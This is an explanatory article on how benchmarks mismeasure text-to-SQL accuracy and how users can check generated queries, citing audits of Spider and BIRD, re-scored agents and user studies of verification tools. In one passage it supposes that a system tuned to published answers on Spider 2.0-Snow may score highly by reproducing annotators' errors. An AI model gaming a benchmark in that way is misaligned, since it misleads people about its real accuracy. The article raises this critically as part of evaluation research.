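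Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, tried the same queries on Loudoun County, which has 36 rows for 16 cities. The gold query overcounts by 20 there, as does any model's query that counts the same way. They also point out that a query could return the right number without reading any table and still be marked correct under execution accuracy.

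Zhu and Choi tried to measure how often comparing results lets a wrong query pass. They report an average false positive rate of 32.8%, which in the usual sense of the term means that about a third of the wrong queries passed. The comparable figure for CodeS on Spider is roughly a quarter. CodeS got about 20% of all questions wrong, including the one in twenty that passed by luck.

If a third of wrong queries pass, a system that scores 82% is wrong on about 27% of the questions, not 18%. This assumes that the rate Zhu and Choi found also holds for the systems on the leaderboard and that every gold query is right.

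Even on a large database, a wrong query can return the correct result by luck. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in *ParSEval* that some errors appear only when the data has particular features, such as duplicates or NULLs. For example, a query that lists cities but omits a necessary `DISTINCT` will still return the correct result on half a million rows if no city repeats.

Scores also depend on the program that compares the results. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) found that these programs differ in how they treat columns, row order and empty results, so the same query can pass one program and fail another.

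### Faulty gold queries

The people who write gold queries make many of the same mistakes as the models. In *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, Jin, Choi and colleagues found four gold queries in Spider 2.0-Snow that end a period at midnight at the start of its last day, like the January report that missed Ben's order. Four others count repeated rows because the annotator didn't check the effect of a join or a similar operation.

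Other faults come from not knowing the subject. A BIRD question asks about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but the gold query uses a column that includes kindergarten. A Spider 2.0-Snow question asks for the weather within 5 kilometers of a point in the Persian Gulf. The gold query swaps the latitude and longitude, which moves the search to northwestern Ukraine.

Jin and colleagues found at least one annotation error in 52.8% of the 498 questions in Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD. For Spider 2.0-Snow, they could check only the 121 questions with a public gold query, and 80 of those (66.1%) had an error. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, a larger version of the study, reports a rate of 62.8% for Spider 2.0-Snow. The first study used a version from before XLANG Lab clarified some ambiguous questions, which may explain the difference. In the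 larger study, an AI agent examined each question first, and human experts judged every case it flagged. The experts then searched the remaining questions for the same kinds of error.

These percentages include ambiguous questions and incorrect hints, so they are not the share of gold queries that are wrong. Zhu and Choi report that 80 gold queries in Mini-Dev (16.1%) needed changing if the questions and hints stay as they are, and 132 (26.5%) if the correctors fix those as well. BIRD's training questions appear to be worse, with faults in 52% of the gold queries in the sample of 2,500. Models trained on the uncorrected questions learn from those faults.

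The error rate makes the 90% score on Spider 2.0-Snow look rather strange. If 62.8% of all its questions had an annotation error, only about 37% would be free of them, so a system that scored 90% would have to match the expected answer on many faulty questions. This could happen innocently, since some faults don't change the result, some ambiguous questions have one clearly more likely reading, and XLANG Lab may have fixed other faults since the audit. But a system adjusted to the published answers could also have learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes, which would raise its score and make it less useful outside the benchmark.

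### Sixteen agents on corrected questions

To see how much the faults affect the rankings, the researchers randomly sampled 100 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. They found errors in 48 and corrected the questions, hints and gold queries.

The researchers also edited some of the data so that wrong queries would no longer return the right answer by chance. One question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so they added a fictional driver whose lap took 11 minutes. A query that sorts the times as text ranks this lap as faster than one of a minute and a half.

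Jin and colleagues re-scored five agents, which are systems that use a model to work through a question in several steps. The larger study covered all 16 open-source agents on the BIRD leaderboard in August 2025. Changes in accuracy ranged from −4 to +19 percentage points, and some agents moved nine places up or down. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh. CHESS, which had scored 62% on the original questions, rose from seventh to tie for first with GenaSQL, previously sixth. Both scored 81%.

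CHESS had often been right already. In 12 cases, it went from a fail to a pass after the researchers changed only the gold query. In 11 of these, the query CHESS had written for the original test matched the new gold query.

OpenSearch-SQL instead fell from 71% to 69%. Correcting the gold query alone turned six of its passes into failures. In four of those cases, it had passed because both it and the annotator had left out `DISTINCT` inside a count.

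A test of 100 questions is too small to establish a new ranking, because a score of 81% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The agents are also dated, and several of those in the first study used GPT-4o. Still, the results show that a lead of a few points on BIRD is weak evidence that a system writes better SQL.

### Google's estimate

Alrashed and colleagues, who work at Google, looked for faulty gold queries in Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark. They ran a verifier over about 3,800 gold queries, and it rejected 1,067. (It runs each query on a small invented database and compares the result with the answer that a language model expects.)

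A rejection could mean that the gold query was wrong or that the verifier was. To find out, Alrashed and colleagues divided the rejected queries into six groups, according to the benchmark and to whether the verifier had accepted another query that a model wrote for the same question. They drew 15 from each group at random and checked all 90 by hand:

| What the verifier did | Gold queries | Checked by hand | Faulty |
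|---|---|---|---|
| rejected the gold query but accepted the model's | 358 | 45 | 43 |
| rejected both | 709 | 45 | 20 |

One of the faulty queries was meant to add up the acres burned in North Carolina in 2006 but used data for New York.

Scaling the results up to the size of each group gives an estimate of 674 faulty gold queries, or more than one in six. The 99% confidence interval runs from 359 to 910. It is wide because 15 queries per group is a small sample, and because its limits are the sums of the limits for the six groups, which makes it wider than necessary.

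The estimate is probably too low in one way, because it leaves out any faulty gold queries that the verifier accepted. But it also counts ambiguous questions as faults, and these made up about a fifth of the 90 cases. Counting only errors in the SQL itself would give a lower figure.

The model that wrote the other queries failed 27% of all questions and 41% of those in BIRD. The paper's summary attributes over two-thirds of such failures to flawed benchmark labels, but the hand-checked sample can't establish this because it consisted of gold queries the verifier had rejected, not questions the model had failed.

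Lucky matches raise scores by counting wrong queries as right, while faulty gold queries mostly lower them by counting right queries as wrong, and the two errors don't reliably cancel. Four of the five agents that Jin and colleagues first re-scored did better after the corrections, even though the edited databases also removed some lucky matches. For those four, at least, the original scores were too low.

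### Questions from astronomers

People who use a particular database every day ask different questions from benchmark annotators. ALeRCE, a database of objects in the night sky, has 25 tables and more than 27,000 users in 139 countries. For *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*, researchers collected 89 questions that ten astronomers might really ask it, and added 21 from their own training workshops. An SQL expert wrote the gold queries.

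Of the thirteen models, GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and two versions of Gemini (3 Flash and 2.5 Pro) did best. These are the failure rates for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Difficulty of the question | Wrong set of rows | Wrong set of columns |
|---|---|---|
| simple | 3% | 6% |
| medium | 56% | 28% |
| hard | 41% | 51% |

An astronomer could therefore rely on the system for a simple lookup but not for much else. The figures include queries that failed to run, so the silent error rate is somewhat lower. The standard is also strict, since a list counts as wrong if it has even one object missing or one too many. A missing star hardly affects a survey of thousands, but it matters to someone who needs that particular star.

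Oddly, the model's queries selected the wrong rows more often on medium questions than on hard ones. With only 110 questions split three ways, this could easily be chance.

In one published example, the gold query includes a rule that the question doesn't mention. An astronomer asks for objects that ALeRCE classifies as young stellar objects with a probability above 0.7. The gold query also requires `ranking = 1`, which keeps only the most likely class for each object. Assuming each object's probabilities add up to 1, this filter makes no difference, because no other class could be more likely. But if the astronomer lowers the limit to 0.3, a query without the filter will also return objects that are more likely to be something else.

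The team has no product to sell and publishes its questions and gold queries. But it measured performance on questions it had collected in advance, all of which the database can answer. It didn't measure how often users receive a wrong list in their daily work, or how often they notice.

### Reports from companies

*Text to SQL* (Dave, 2026) describes three companies that gave their business users an AI assistant that writes database queries. In the first week, everyone was delighted. In the third, someone received a number that "looks off", and an analyst found that the assistant had used the wrong table. By the fourth week, people had gone back to asking the analyst, because they expected to need the analyst to check the assistant's answer anyway. All three companies stopped using the tool within a few months.

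Dave attributes this to users being unable to tell which answers were wrong, and argues that a tool that is right 95% of the time is of little use if every answer needs checking. The 95% is illustrative, but the argument is sound for reports with several figures. If each figure has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all ten figures in a weekly report will be right in only 60% of weeks. At BIRD's 82%, that share falls to 14%.

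The post provides little evidence because it doesn't name the companies, count the users or measure an error rate. It also says that other companies got value from these tools after agreeing on definitions and preparing the data. Dave sells database consulting, so he may benefit from the database work the post recommends, but that doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

The post overstates the quality of the SQL itself by calling it flawless. Claude Opus 4.6 failed most of the tasks in LiveSQLBench, even though the benchmark supplies the definitions. Wrong tables and undefined terms may well have been the main problem at those three companies.

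Baidu, the Chinese search company, has had more success. *CoeusBI*, by Lian, Li and colleagues, describes an assistant that serves thousands of users a day across the company's video, search and advertising businesses. It has some of the same faults found on benchmarks. Joins make the SQL less accurate, and the right column is harder to find in tables with very many columns. The system therefore combines tables in advance so that each query has to search only one table.

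Unlike Dave, the Baidu team could test its system on the company's own production data. The team reports better accuracy and user satisfaction than with existing methods, though it was evaluating its own system. Daily use and satisfaction show that people find the assistant worth using, but users may be satisfied with a wrong number that looks right.

Anthropic and OpenAI also run assistants on their own data, and both sell the models behind them. The complaints Anthropic quotes come only from users who noticed something wrong.

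To measure how often its assistant is silently wrong, a company would have to have someone who knows the business check a random sample of its answers, including those that nobody questioned. None of these accounts includes such a check. The nearest substitute is Liao and colleagues' test on one company's real questions, where Claude Code failed four out of five even when given the right business rules. Those questions required unusually long queries, so the error rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

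## Checking a generated query when you can read SQL

Suppose the owner of the three-table shop can read SQL, and the assistant shows its query next to the answer. The owner asks again for the total value of all orders, the model again joins `orders` to `shipments`, and the answer is again 550. These are some ways to find out whether to believe it, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Say what one row of the result should represent.
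2. Match every filter to words in the question, and every condition in the question to a filter.
3. Compare the number of distinct keys before and after each join.
4. Compare one total with a figure you already trust.
5. Run the inner parts of the query separately.
6. Run the query on a few invented records with a known answer.

The first two need only careful reading. All six are familiar advice, but none of the studies described below tested the whole list.

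### What one row represents

Kimball Group, a consultancy known for its methods of designing reporting databases, tells designers to settle the grain of a table before anything else, because the grain "establishes exactly what a single fact table row represents". It also helps to settle what one row of a query's result should represent before checking the query. "How much has each customer spent?" calls for one row per customer, and the shop has three customers. An owner who works this out first will notice that the query returned only two rows and will look for the missing customer, Cho.

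The query returns only a total, so the owner has to think about the rows the database adds up to get it. There should be one row per order, but the join to `shipments` produces one row per parcel. Adding up order amounts over those rows is safe only if every order ships in exactly one parcel.

Averages also need checking. The query that returned an average order value of 225 first built a list with one row per customer, so it averaged over customers rather than orders. In *Good Data Analysis*, a guide for analysts at Google, Riley warns that the definition of a ratio often leaves this kind of choice unstated. The users in "queries per user", for example, could be only the people who searched, everyone who visited that day, or everyone with an active account.

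This step doesn't show whether the right records went into each row. A table with exactly one row per customer can still include orders from the wrong month.

### Matching filters to the question

The next step is to go through the question phrase by phrase and find the part of the query that implements each condition, then check that each filter in the query is justified by words in the question. This exposes missing brackets, as in the query for orders above 150 from Ana or Ben, if the reader remembers that SQL applies `AND` before `OR`.

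It also helps to check whether a condition applies to single records or to whole groups, since Stanford CS145 lists confusing the two among the usual faults in generated SQL. If the owner asks which customers have spent more than 250 in total, `WHERE amount > 250` keeps only Ben's order, because the database checks each order before grouping. `HAVING SUM(amount) > 250` checks each customer's total after grouping and returns both Ana and Ben.

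A query's filters deserve close attention. *Qr-Hint* (2024), a paper on a tool that gives students hints about their SQL, reports that 130 of 341 faulty student queries had errors in the `WHERE` clause.

Looking at the rows a filter removes can expose faults that are hard to see in its text. Riley advises analysts to count how much data each filter takes out. The January filter that ended at `'2026-01-31'` removes two of the shop's four orders, and listing them shows that one is dated January 31. Another quick test is to run a filter and its opposite and check that together they return every order. Two orders have `customer = 'Ana'` and one has `customer <> 'Ana'`. The fourth is missing from both results because it belongs to the guest, whose missing name satisfies neither condition.

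Analysts often combine reading with looking at data in this way. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) observed 22 analysts checking an AI's work, and 17 of them consulted data tables while examining its procedure.

Matching the query's filters to the question doesn't reveal a rule that appears in neither, such as the exclusion of refunds. You can also miss an inner join that acts as a filter. The query that returned 550 has no `WHERE` clause, but its inner join leaves out every order that hasn't shipped.

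### Counting keys around a join

A common way to check a join is to count the rows before and after it. For the query that returned 550, this count is misleading. The shop has four orders and the joined list has four rows, because the join dropped order 3 and repeated order 2. Counting distinct order numbers as well exposes the fault:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS all_rows,
       COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id) AS distinct_orders
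FROM orders o
JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.order_id;
```

| | Rows | Distinct order numbers |
|---|---|---|
| `orders` on its own | 4 | 4 |
| after the inner join | 4 | 3 |
| after a left join | 5 | 4 |

The last line shows why the owner needs both counts. After a left join, the count of distinct orders is correct again at four, but the result has five rows. Both counts should stay at four if the query sums order amounts.

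A fall in the number of keys isn't always an error. If the owner had asked for the value of shipped orders, order 3 should have dropped out. The count only shows that something is missing, and the owner has to decide whether it should be. When a query joins two tables, counting the keys of both shows whether either has lost any. Joining `customers` to `orders` reduces the distinct order numbers from four to three, because the guest's order is dropped, and the distinct customers from three to two, because Cho is dropped.

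The counts can look right even when the join uses the wrong columns. If two tables both number their records from 1, joining them on those numbers pairs almost every record with exactly one other, even if the records are unrelated. The counts also describe only today's data, so the owner has to check the keys in the schema to find out whether rows could repeat later.

### Comparing with a trusted figure

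Suppose the shop's payment provider reports sales of 650 to date. The 550 from the faulty join doesn't match, and neither does the 850 from the left join or the 600 from adding up the per-customer totals. If nobody has a trusted figure for the exact question, the owner can remove filters until the query covers something already reported, such as a whole month or the whole shop.

Riley recommends assuming that a new figure is wrong if it isn't roughly in line with past ones, until there is good reason to think otherwise. Riley also recommends measuring the same thing in more than one way. For example, an average of 225 over four orders would imply total sales of 900, so if the owner knows the total is 650, they can reject the average without any outside source.

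Comparing the result with a trusted figure is the only one of the six steps that can reveal a business rule the owner has forgotten or never knew. If the accountant's report gives sales of 450 and the query gives 650, the difference of 200 is the amount of order 2, and looking up that order shows the refund. But the comparison works only if the trusted figure follows the right rule. The payment provider's figure of 650 includes the refunded order, so the query's wrong total would match it and appear correct.

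A small error, such as leaving out the last day of a month, can also go unnoticed. A figure someone only expects is a poor substitute for a recorded one. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites research in which people gave more weight to wrong AI estimates when they agreed with people's own initial mistakes.

Few people seem to check generated code by reading it. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) reports how 18 data visualization practitioners check the output of language models. Eight looked for visible errors, but only two compared the output with trusted sources, and only two read through the code.

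### Running the inner parts

Queries often contain smaller queries, and running one of these alone can reveal a silent error. The query for customers who have never ordered returned nothing. Its inner query, `SELECT customer FROM orders`, returns Ana, Ana, Ben and NULL when run alone. A reader who knows that `NOT IN` matches no rows when its list contains a NULL can then see why the full query returned nothing.

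The check works even better on the query that wrongly listed everyone as having ordered. The inner part, `SELECT name FROM orders`, produces an error message when run on its own because `orders` has no `name` column.

Some inner queries, including most that follow `NOT EXISTS`, refer to the outer query on purpose, so they will fail when run alone even if they are correct. The owner can test them by replacing the reference to the outer query with a single value, such as Cho's name.

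If a query has no subquery, the owner can build it up one join or filter at a time and check the rows at each step. Stanford CS145 does this with its query for people who don't listen to Taylor Swift. After the joins, Mickey has one row per song played. The filter removes his Taylor Swift rows but keeps his Beatles row, so he stays in the result even though he listens to Taylor Swift. This error is much easier to see in the rows than in the SQL.

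A query can be wrong even when each of its parts is correct. The query meant to find students without friends used `INTERSECT` instead of `EXCEPT`, so its result was wrong even if both inner lists were correct.

### A tiny case with a known answer

The last step is to run the query on invented records. In PostgreSQL, the owner can put them directly above the generated query, where they replace the real tables of the same names for that one run:

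```sql
WITH orders (order_id, amount) AS
       (VALUES (1, 1), (2, 10), (3, 100)),
     shipments (shipment_id, order_id) AS
       (VALUES ('A', 1), ('B', 2), ('C', 2))
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS total
FROM orders o
JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.order_id;
```

The orders are for 1, 10 and 100, so the total should be 111, but the query returns 21. The digits show that it missed the order of 100, counted the order of 10 twice and counted the order of 1 once. This makes it easy to tell apart the two faults, which partly cancelled in the real data.

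A case like this tests only the situations its author thought of. The faulty repair with a left join and `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)` would pass here too, because the invented amounts all differ. Invented records also reflect their author's beliefs about the database. Someone who wrongly thinks it stores gender as "Female" will write "Female" in the test records too, and the faulty query will pass.

The hard part is choosing records on which a wrong query gives a wrong answer. *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples* (2019) describes a teaching tool, tried in a class of about 170 students, that finds such records by comparing a student's query with the correct one. The shop's owner has no correct query to compare with, so the owner must work out the expected answer by hand. Software can also generate test data.

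Only the comparison with the accountant's figure could have caught the refund. Without such a figure, the owner needs a colleague who knows the business. Riley recommends showing an analysis to a peer, preferably one who knows the data, before anyone else sees it.

### Skilled users with and without an assistant

In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) compared people who used an assistant with people who wrote SQL by hand. They recruited 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL and randomly assigned ten to each method. Everyone answered the same 12 questions from BIRD, about books, world geography and members of the US Congress.

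The assistant was a commercial product that ran on GPT-4o in spring 2025. It suggested relevant tables, wrote a query and displayed it in an editor, where the user could change it, request another or run it. It withheld queries that failed to run. The other group worked with the same data in the ordinary editor of Snowflake, a database platform.

| | With the assistant | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
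| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers that looked normal | 34 of 65 | 26 of 43 |

People with the assistant took 31% less time per question. They also scored 18 points lower on accuracy, though the evidence for this is weaker. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). The time saved roughly offset the lower accuracy, so both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour.

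For someone who receives only the result, the last line of the table matters most. These wrong answers came from queries that ran without errors and returned a believable, non-empty table. Combined with the correct answers, they show how far a normal-looking result could be trusted: 38% of such results were wrong in the assistant group and 25% in the other. (This leaves out six wrong answers that Ipeirotis and Zheng couldn't classify.)

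One of the easiest questions was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten people with the assistant submitted a query with the filter `LIKE '%Adam%'`, or a version of it that ignores capitals. The percent signs allow any text before and after, so the query also counted Douglas Adams, Ansel Adams and Abigail Adams. It returned 39 instead of 21, but 39 looks plausible to anyone who doesn't already know how many authors in the bookshop's database are named Adam. Listing the names instead of counting them would have quickly revealed the mistake.

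Ipeirotis and Zheng also had recordings of 11 participants thinking aloud, four with the assistant and seven without. They compared tasks on which a participant said something positive, such as "okay, looks good", with the rest:

| | Correct with a positive remark | Correct without one |
|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 57% | 38% |
| By hand | 65% | 67% |

The difference in the assistant group could easily be chance (p = 0.43), and there was almost no difference in the group working by hand. Some of these remarks were about an intermediate step rather than the final answer, which may make the comparison less clear. Confusion was a better indicator of whether an answer was right. With the assistant, participants got 31% of tasks right when they sounded confused and 67% when they didn't. By hand, the figures were 57% and 88%.

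Participants in both groups spent longer on average on the questions they got wrong, so haste doesn't seem to explain the errors. They also looked at the tables or columns during nearly every task, so they weren't skipping checks altogether.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Each group had only ten people, so one bad session affected the results. One participant's assistant timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and all 11 counted as wrong. Without that person, the assistant group's accuracy rises to 50%, and the gap shrinks to 14 points (p = 0.14). Ipeirotis and Zheng keep the session in the main result because timeouts are part of using a real product. That is fair for judging the product, but timeouts don't measure whether people notice wrong queries.

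Every question also came with a hint that named the relevant columns and sometimes the operations to use. Real users would have to work these out or leave them to the model. The hint for the Adam question, `author_name LIKE 'Adam'`, was narrower than the gold query, which also counts names such as Adam-Troy Castro. Six people, five of them in the group that wrote SQL by hand, followed the hint and were marked wrong. Accepting their answers would widen the gap to 22 points (p = 0.05).

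Participants received a fixed $100, so wrong answers did not reduce their pay. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, which would presumably write fewer wrong queries, though the remaining ones wouldn't necessarily be easier to notice.

The paper's history is another reason for caution. The first version, from November 2025, reported accuracy figures that supported the opposite conclusion. Ipeirotis and Zheng later found they couldn't trace those figures to graded answers, so they dropped them and graded every submitted query again. The new figures are easier to trust because they have published the data and scripts.

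The study didn't measure how often people catch a wrong query, which is its biggest gap. The software saved the final queries but not the ones the model first wrote, so nobody can tell how often a participant fixed a wrong query, accepted one or made a correct one wrong. Ipeirotis and Zheng suggest planting wrong queries and counting how many users notice.

### Experiments with planted errors

In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people queries that ran but contained an error. Half had used SQL for less than a year, and four for more than six years. The participants knew each query was faulty and had up to 20 minutes to repair it.

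One query was meant to find gas station customers whose consumption had grown for at least three months in a row. It compared each month with the first month instead of the previous one. The result would therefore include a customer who consumed 100, 300 and 200 in successive months, even though consumption fell in the third month.

Each participant had ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, for three of the four tasks and only a search engine for the other. They produced a correct repair in 23 of 43 attempts with ChatGPT and 1 of 16 without it. Sullivan and colleagues treat comparisons between the two conditions as exploratory because the numbers of tasks were so uneven. Across both conditions, 13 of the 37 repairs that participants finished, about a third, were still wrong, even though participants knew that the queries contained errors.

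Most participants used the quicker checks. Thirteen traced their repaired query clause by clause, and 13 ran it and looked at the output. Three checked individual rows against the task. Only one built a small set of invented records, and two others said they would have done so with more time.

GPT-5.4 did much better alone than participants did with ChatGPT. Given the question and the faulty query, it returned the right result in 90–100% of runs on each of the four tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on three tasks but 0% on the fourth, apparently because it interpreted "consecutive months" differently from the reference query. Participants did worse partly because they often didn't ask ChatGPT to solve the problem. They asked it to find or fix the error in only about a quarter of their prompts, and more than half of the prompts that involved SQL left out both the task description and the schema.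 Some participants, especially undergraduates, did this on purpose because they wanted to learn.

A reader who only wants to find the error is therefore better off giving a second model the original question along with the query. But this test used only faulty queries, so it doesn't show how often a model would "correct" a query that was already right. The task descriptions also contained everything needed to find the errors, unlike a request that depends on an unwritten refund rule.

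In the study by Sullivan and colleagues, participants knew that something was wrong. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested people who didn't know which results were faulty. They showed 90 people with data-related jobs ten statements about an online shop's visitors, four of which were wrong. One group of 30 also saw the Python code behind the statements and its output, and another 30 saw only the statements. (The last group used a tool that the researchers had developed, which marked the errors in red.) Participants rated each statement from −3, very inaccurate, to +3, very accurate:

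| | Correct statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| With code | 2.40 | 0.03 |

Code clearly helped. People without it rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones, while people with it rated them much lower. But an average close to zero means the group as a whole neither accepted nor rejected the wrong statements. More than half of the group with code had beginner coding experience or none, so experts might have done better.

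Two of the wrong statements came from a missing filter. In one, the code calculated how visitors of all ages had reached the site, but the statement presented the result as being about people aged 45 to 70. One participant explained a favorable rating by saying that "the facts mostly matched the code outputs and calculations". A statement can match the output even when a filter is missing, because the output comes from the same faulty code. To find the mistake, someone has to look in the code for the age range that the statement mentions.

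## Checking an answer when you cannot read SQL

An assistant can print its SQL next to the total of 550 that should have been 650, but this helps only an owner who can read SQL, and many users can't. Ipeirotis and Zheng's participants all knew SQL, and the two write that how other people check a generated query "remains an open question".

Researchers have tried presenting the query as English sentences, rows of data, diagrams or dialogue. In one trial, such aids made no measurable difference. In two others, people with no knowledge of SQL did nearly as well as experts.

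### One query in several forms

The query behind the 550 joins `orders` to `shipments` and adds up the amounts. A tool called DIY (Debug-It-Yourself) would break it into steps and describe them in English, roughly like this:

1. Merge the data in `orders` and `shipments`.
2. Return the sum of `amount`.

DIY also shows the rows that each step produces. Under step 1, the owner would see order 2 listed twice and no order 3, a problem that the words "Merge the data" don't suggest. *DIY*, by Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, uses a small sample of the database so that people can check the result with a quick calculation by hand. They can see the problem only if the sample includes an order like 2 or 3.

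DIY also links words in the question to parts of the query, and the user can pick a different table or column from a drop-down menu. That would help if the model had used `net_amount` for "value", but not here, because no word in the question corresponds to `shipments`, and the menus can replace a table but not remove one.

*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes STEPS, a program that lets users correct a query by editing its explanation. STEPS uses fixed rules to translate each part of the SQL into a sentence, and lists the sentences in the order the database runs those parts. The owner could change step 1 to "In table `orders`", and STEPS would rewrite that part of the query and leave the rest alone.

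*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024), built on top of STEPS, connects the sentences to the data. Pointing at the word "shipments" opens that table, pointing at a column name highlights the column, and clicking a step shows the rows at that stage. SQLucid computes these rows from the full database because users of DIY had been confused when results from the sample differed from the real ones.

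*SQLVis* (Miedema and Fletcher, 2021) uses diagrams to explain queries to people who are learning SQL. It would draw the shop's two tables with a line between the `order_id` columns. The owner might well ask what shipments have to do with the value of orders, which is the right question. But the diagram contains no data, so it can't show that one order appears twice.

QueryVis also draws diagrams, mainly to make the logic of nested queries easier to follow. It doesn't yet cover grouping, but in a search for customers who have never ordered, it would put a dashed box around `orders` to show that no such order exists. *QueryVis* (Leventidis, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a test on 42 people who had passed a short SQL exam. Participants worked out what a query meant 20% faster from the diagram than from the SQL. They also made 21% fewer errors, but that could be chance (p = 0.15),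 and having both the diagram and the SQL was no faster than having the SQL alone. The researchers had planned for 84 participants and excluded another 38 who they believed had cheated. The participants also already knew SQL, and reading a query correctly is only part of the owner's task.

MISP uses dialogue while the model is writing the query. When the model's confidence in part of the query is low, the software prompts the user with a question, such as whether to include a certain column, and the answer guides the model. An assistant can also clarify what the user's question means before writing any of the query. If the model's confidence in using `shipments` is high, the owner gets no question about it, so the method is weakest against confident mistakes.

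### When every query is wrong

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, compared three of these aids with no aid. Of the 26 people they recruited at a US university, nine had little or no experience of SQL, ten knew the basics and seven were experienced. Each person worked on repairing queries in a web application for 45 minutes, with a randomly chosen aid for each query, and got through 22 on average. The queries were real mistakes that models older than GPT-4 had made on Spider questions.

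| Aid | Correct repairs | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| none: edit the SQL directly | 55% | 110 seconds |
| steps with results (DIY) | 56% | 111 seconds |
| diagrams (SQLVis) | 60% | 116 seconds |
| dialogue (MISP) | 53% | 129 seconds |

Differences of this size would often arise by chance (p = 0.82 for accuracy and 0.52 for time). On easy queries, the aids slowed people down. Direct editing took 32 seconds on average, compared with 56 for the steps, 79 for the diagrams and 96 for the dialogue.

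The aids may still be useful. Participants used the steps and the diagrams in only about a hundred tasks each, so chance could shift either accuracy figure by about ten points. Ning and colleagues also blurred the comparison by counting a task as direct editing if the participant ignored the aid and edited the SQL. Experienced users did this often because they could spot many errors at a glance, and their quick successes presumably raised the score of the condition without an aid.

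The researchers also dropped every task in which a participant clicked "Next" without changing the query. These were less than 10% of the total, and some participants had probably given up. But anyone who thought a wrong query was correct would also have clicked "Next", so the analysis leaves out the cases in which people missed a silent error.

They also had reason to expect an error, since all the queries were wrong and the tutorial video covered how to fix errors. An owner looking at 550 has no such warning.

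Novices opened the steps in 86% of the tasks that offered them and the diagrams in 88%, compared with 53% and 43% for experienced users. Half of the participants ranked the steps as the most useful of the four options. Sixteen of the 26 ranked the dialogue last, partly because its corrections introduced new errors. When one person asked it to change an output column, it also changed the join.

Most participants found the steps good for locating errors, but half said the steps were no use for repairing them. People couldn't add or remove anything with the menus, and they had no way to check their repairs. One participant said, "I did not trust my own edits", and didn't trust the tool's suggestions either.

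For the shop's owner, finding the error matters more than being able to fix it. An owner who notices that order 2 is listed twice can ask the assistant again or call a colleague instead of putting the wrong figure, 550, in the accounts. The trial scored only finished repairs, so it can't show whether the steps helped people find errors they then failed to fix.

### When some queries are right

The trials of STEPS and SQLucid are closer to the owner's situation. Participants read a description of a task, typed a question in their own words, received a query and decided whether to accept it. In the SQLucid trial, the first query was right about half the time.

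In both trials, each participant used three tools, with eight Spider tasks and ten minutes for each tool. The STEPS trial had 24 participants, ten of whom had never used SQL. The SQLucid trial had 30, including 15 who had never used it.

| Tool | STEPS trial: finished, of 8 | Correct when finished | SQLucid trial: finished, of 8 | Correct when finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS or SQLucid | 6.7 | 86% | 6.6 | 85% |
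| DIY | 5.4 | 68% | 5.4 | 67% |
| MISP | 3.0 | 57% | 3.0 | 56% |

The last column also gives a rate of undetected errors. People in the SQLucid trial believed their query was right when they finished a task, but 44% of these queries were wrong with MISP, 33% with DIY and 15% with SQLucid.

With SQLucid, people who did not know SQL did almost as well as people who wrote it fluently. They averaged 5.4 correct answers on the eight tasks, compared with 5.9. Only five participants were fluent, so the real gap could be larger, but the result is still encouraging for someone in the owner's position.

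The samples in the two trials may well overlap, so it is safer to treat the trials as one piece of evidence. The same group ran both, and the results for DIY and MISP are almost identical. In both papers, sessions averaged 79 minutes and a participant labeled P12 makes nearly the same remark about learning SQL from the tool.

### Why the trials disagree

The 85% accuracy with SQLucid is not directly comparable to the 56% with DIY's steps in the trial by Ning and colleagues. The SQLucid figure includes answers where the first query was already right, while the DIY figure covers only repairs of queries that were wrong to begin with.

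A rough calculation makes the results easier to compare. If participants in the SQLucid trial left the correct queries alone, they must have repaired about seven in ten of the wrong ones to get from 48% correct at the start to 85% at the end. The same calculation gives a little over a third for DIY and one in ten for MISP. It is rough because the final percentages leave out unfinished tasks, which were probably the harder ones. By this measure SQLucid still does better than anything in the earlier trial, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

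DIY, however, did much worse in the STEPS trial than in the earlier one, probably because its users could see the SQL but had only the menus to change it. In the earlier trial, they could also edit the SQL directly when the menus weren't enough.

Tian and colleagues also ran a simulation, which showed that DIY's menus can fix few errors. They replaced the participant with a program that had the gold query, identified every error and made every correction the tool allowed. They scored the queries by comparing the parts of the SQL rather than the results. The model initially got 57.6% of the queries right, and the program's corrections raised this to only 64.7% with DIY, compared with 97.9% with STEPS. DIY's low scores in the later trials therefore reflect a weak means of repair at least as much as a weak explanation, so they are poor evidence about whether its steps help people notice errors.

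The two later trials show that editing sentences works better than menus or multiple-choice questions. Neither had a condition without any aid, so they don't show how much any of these methods improves on just looking at the answer.

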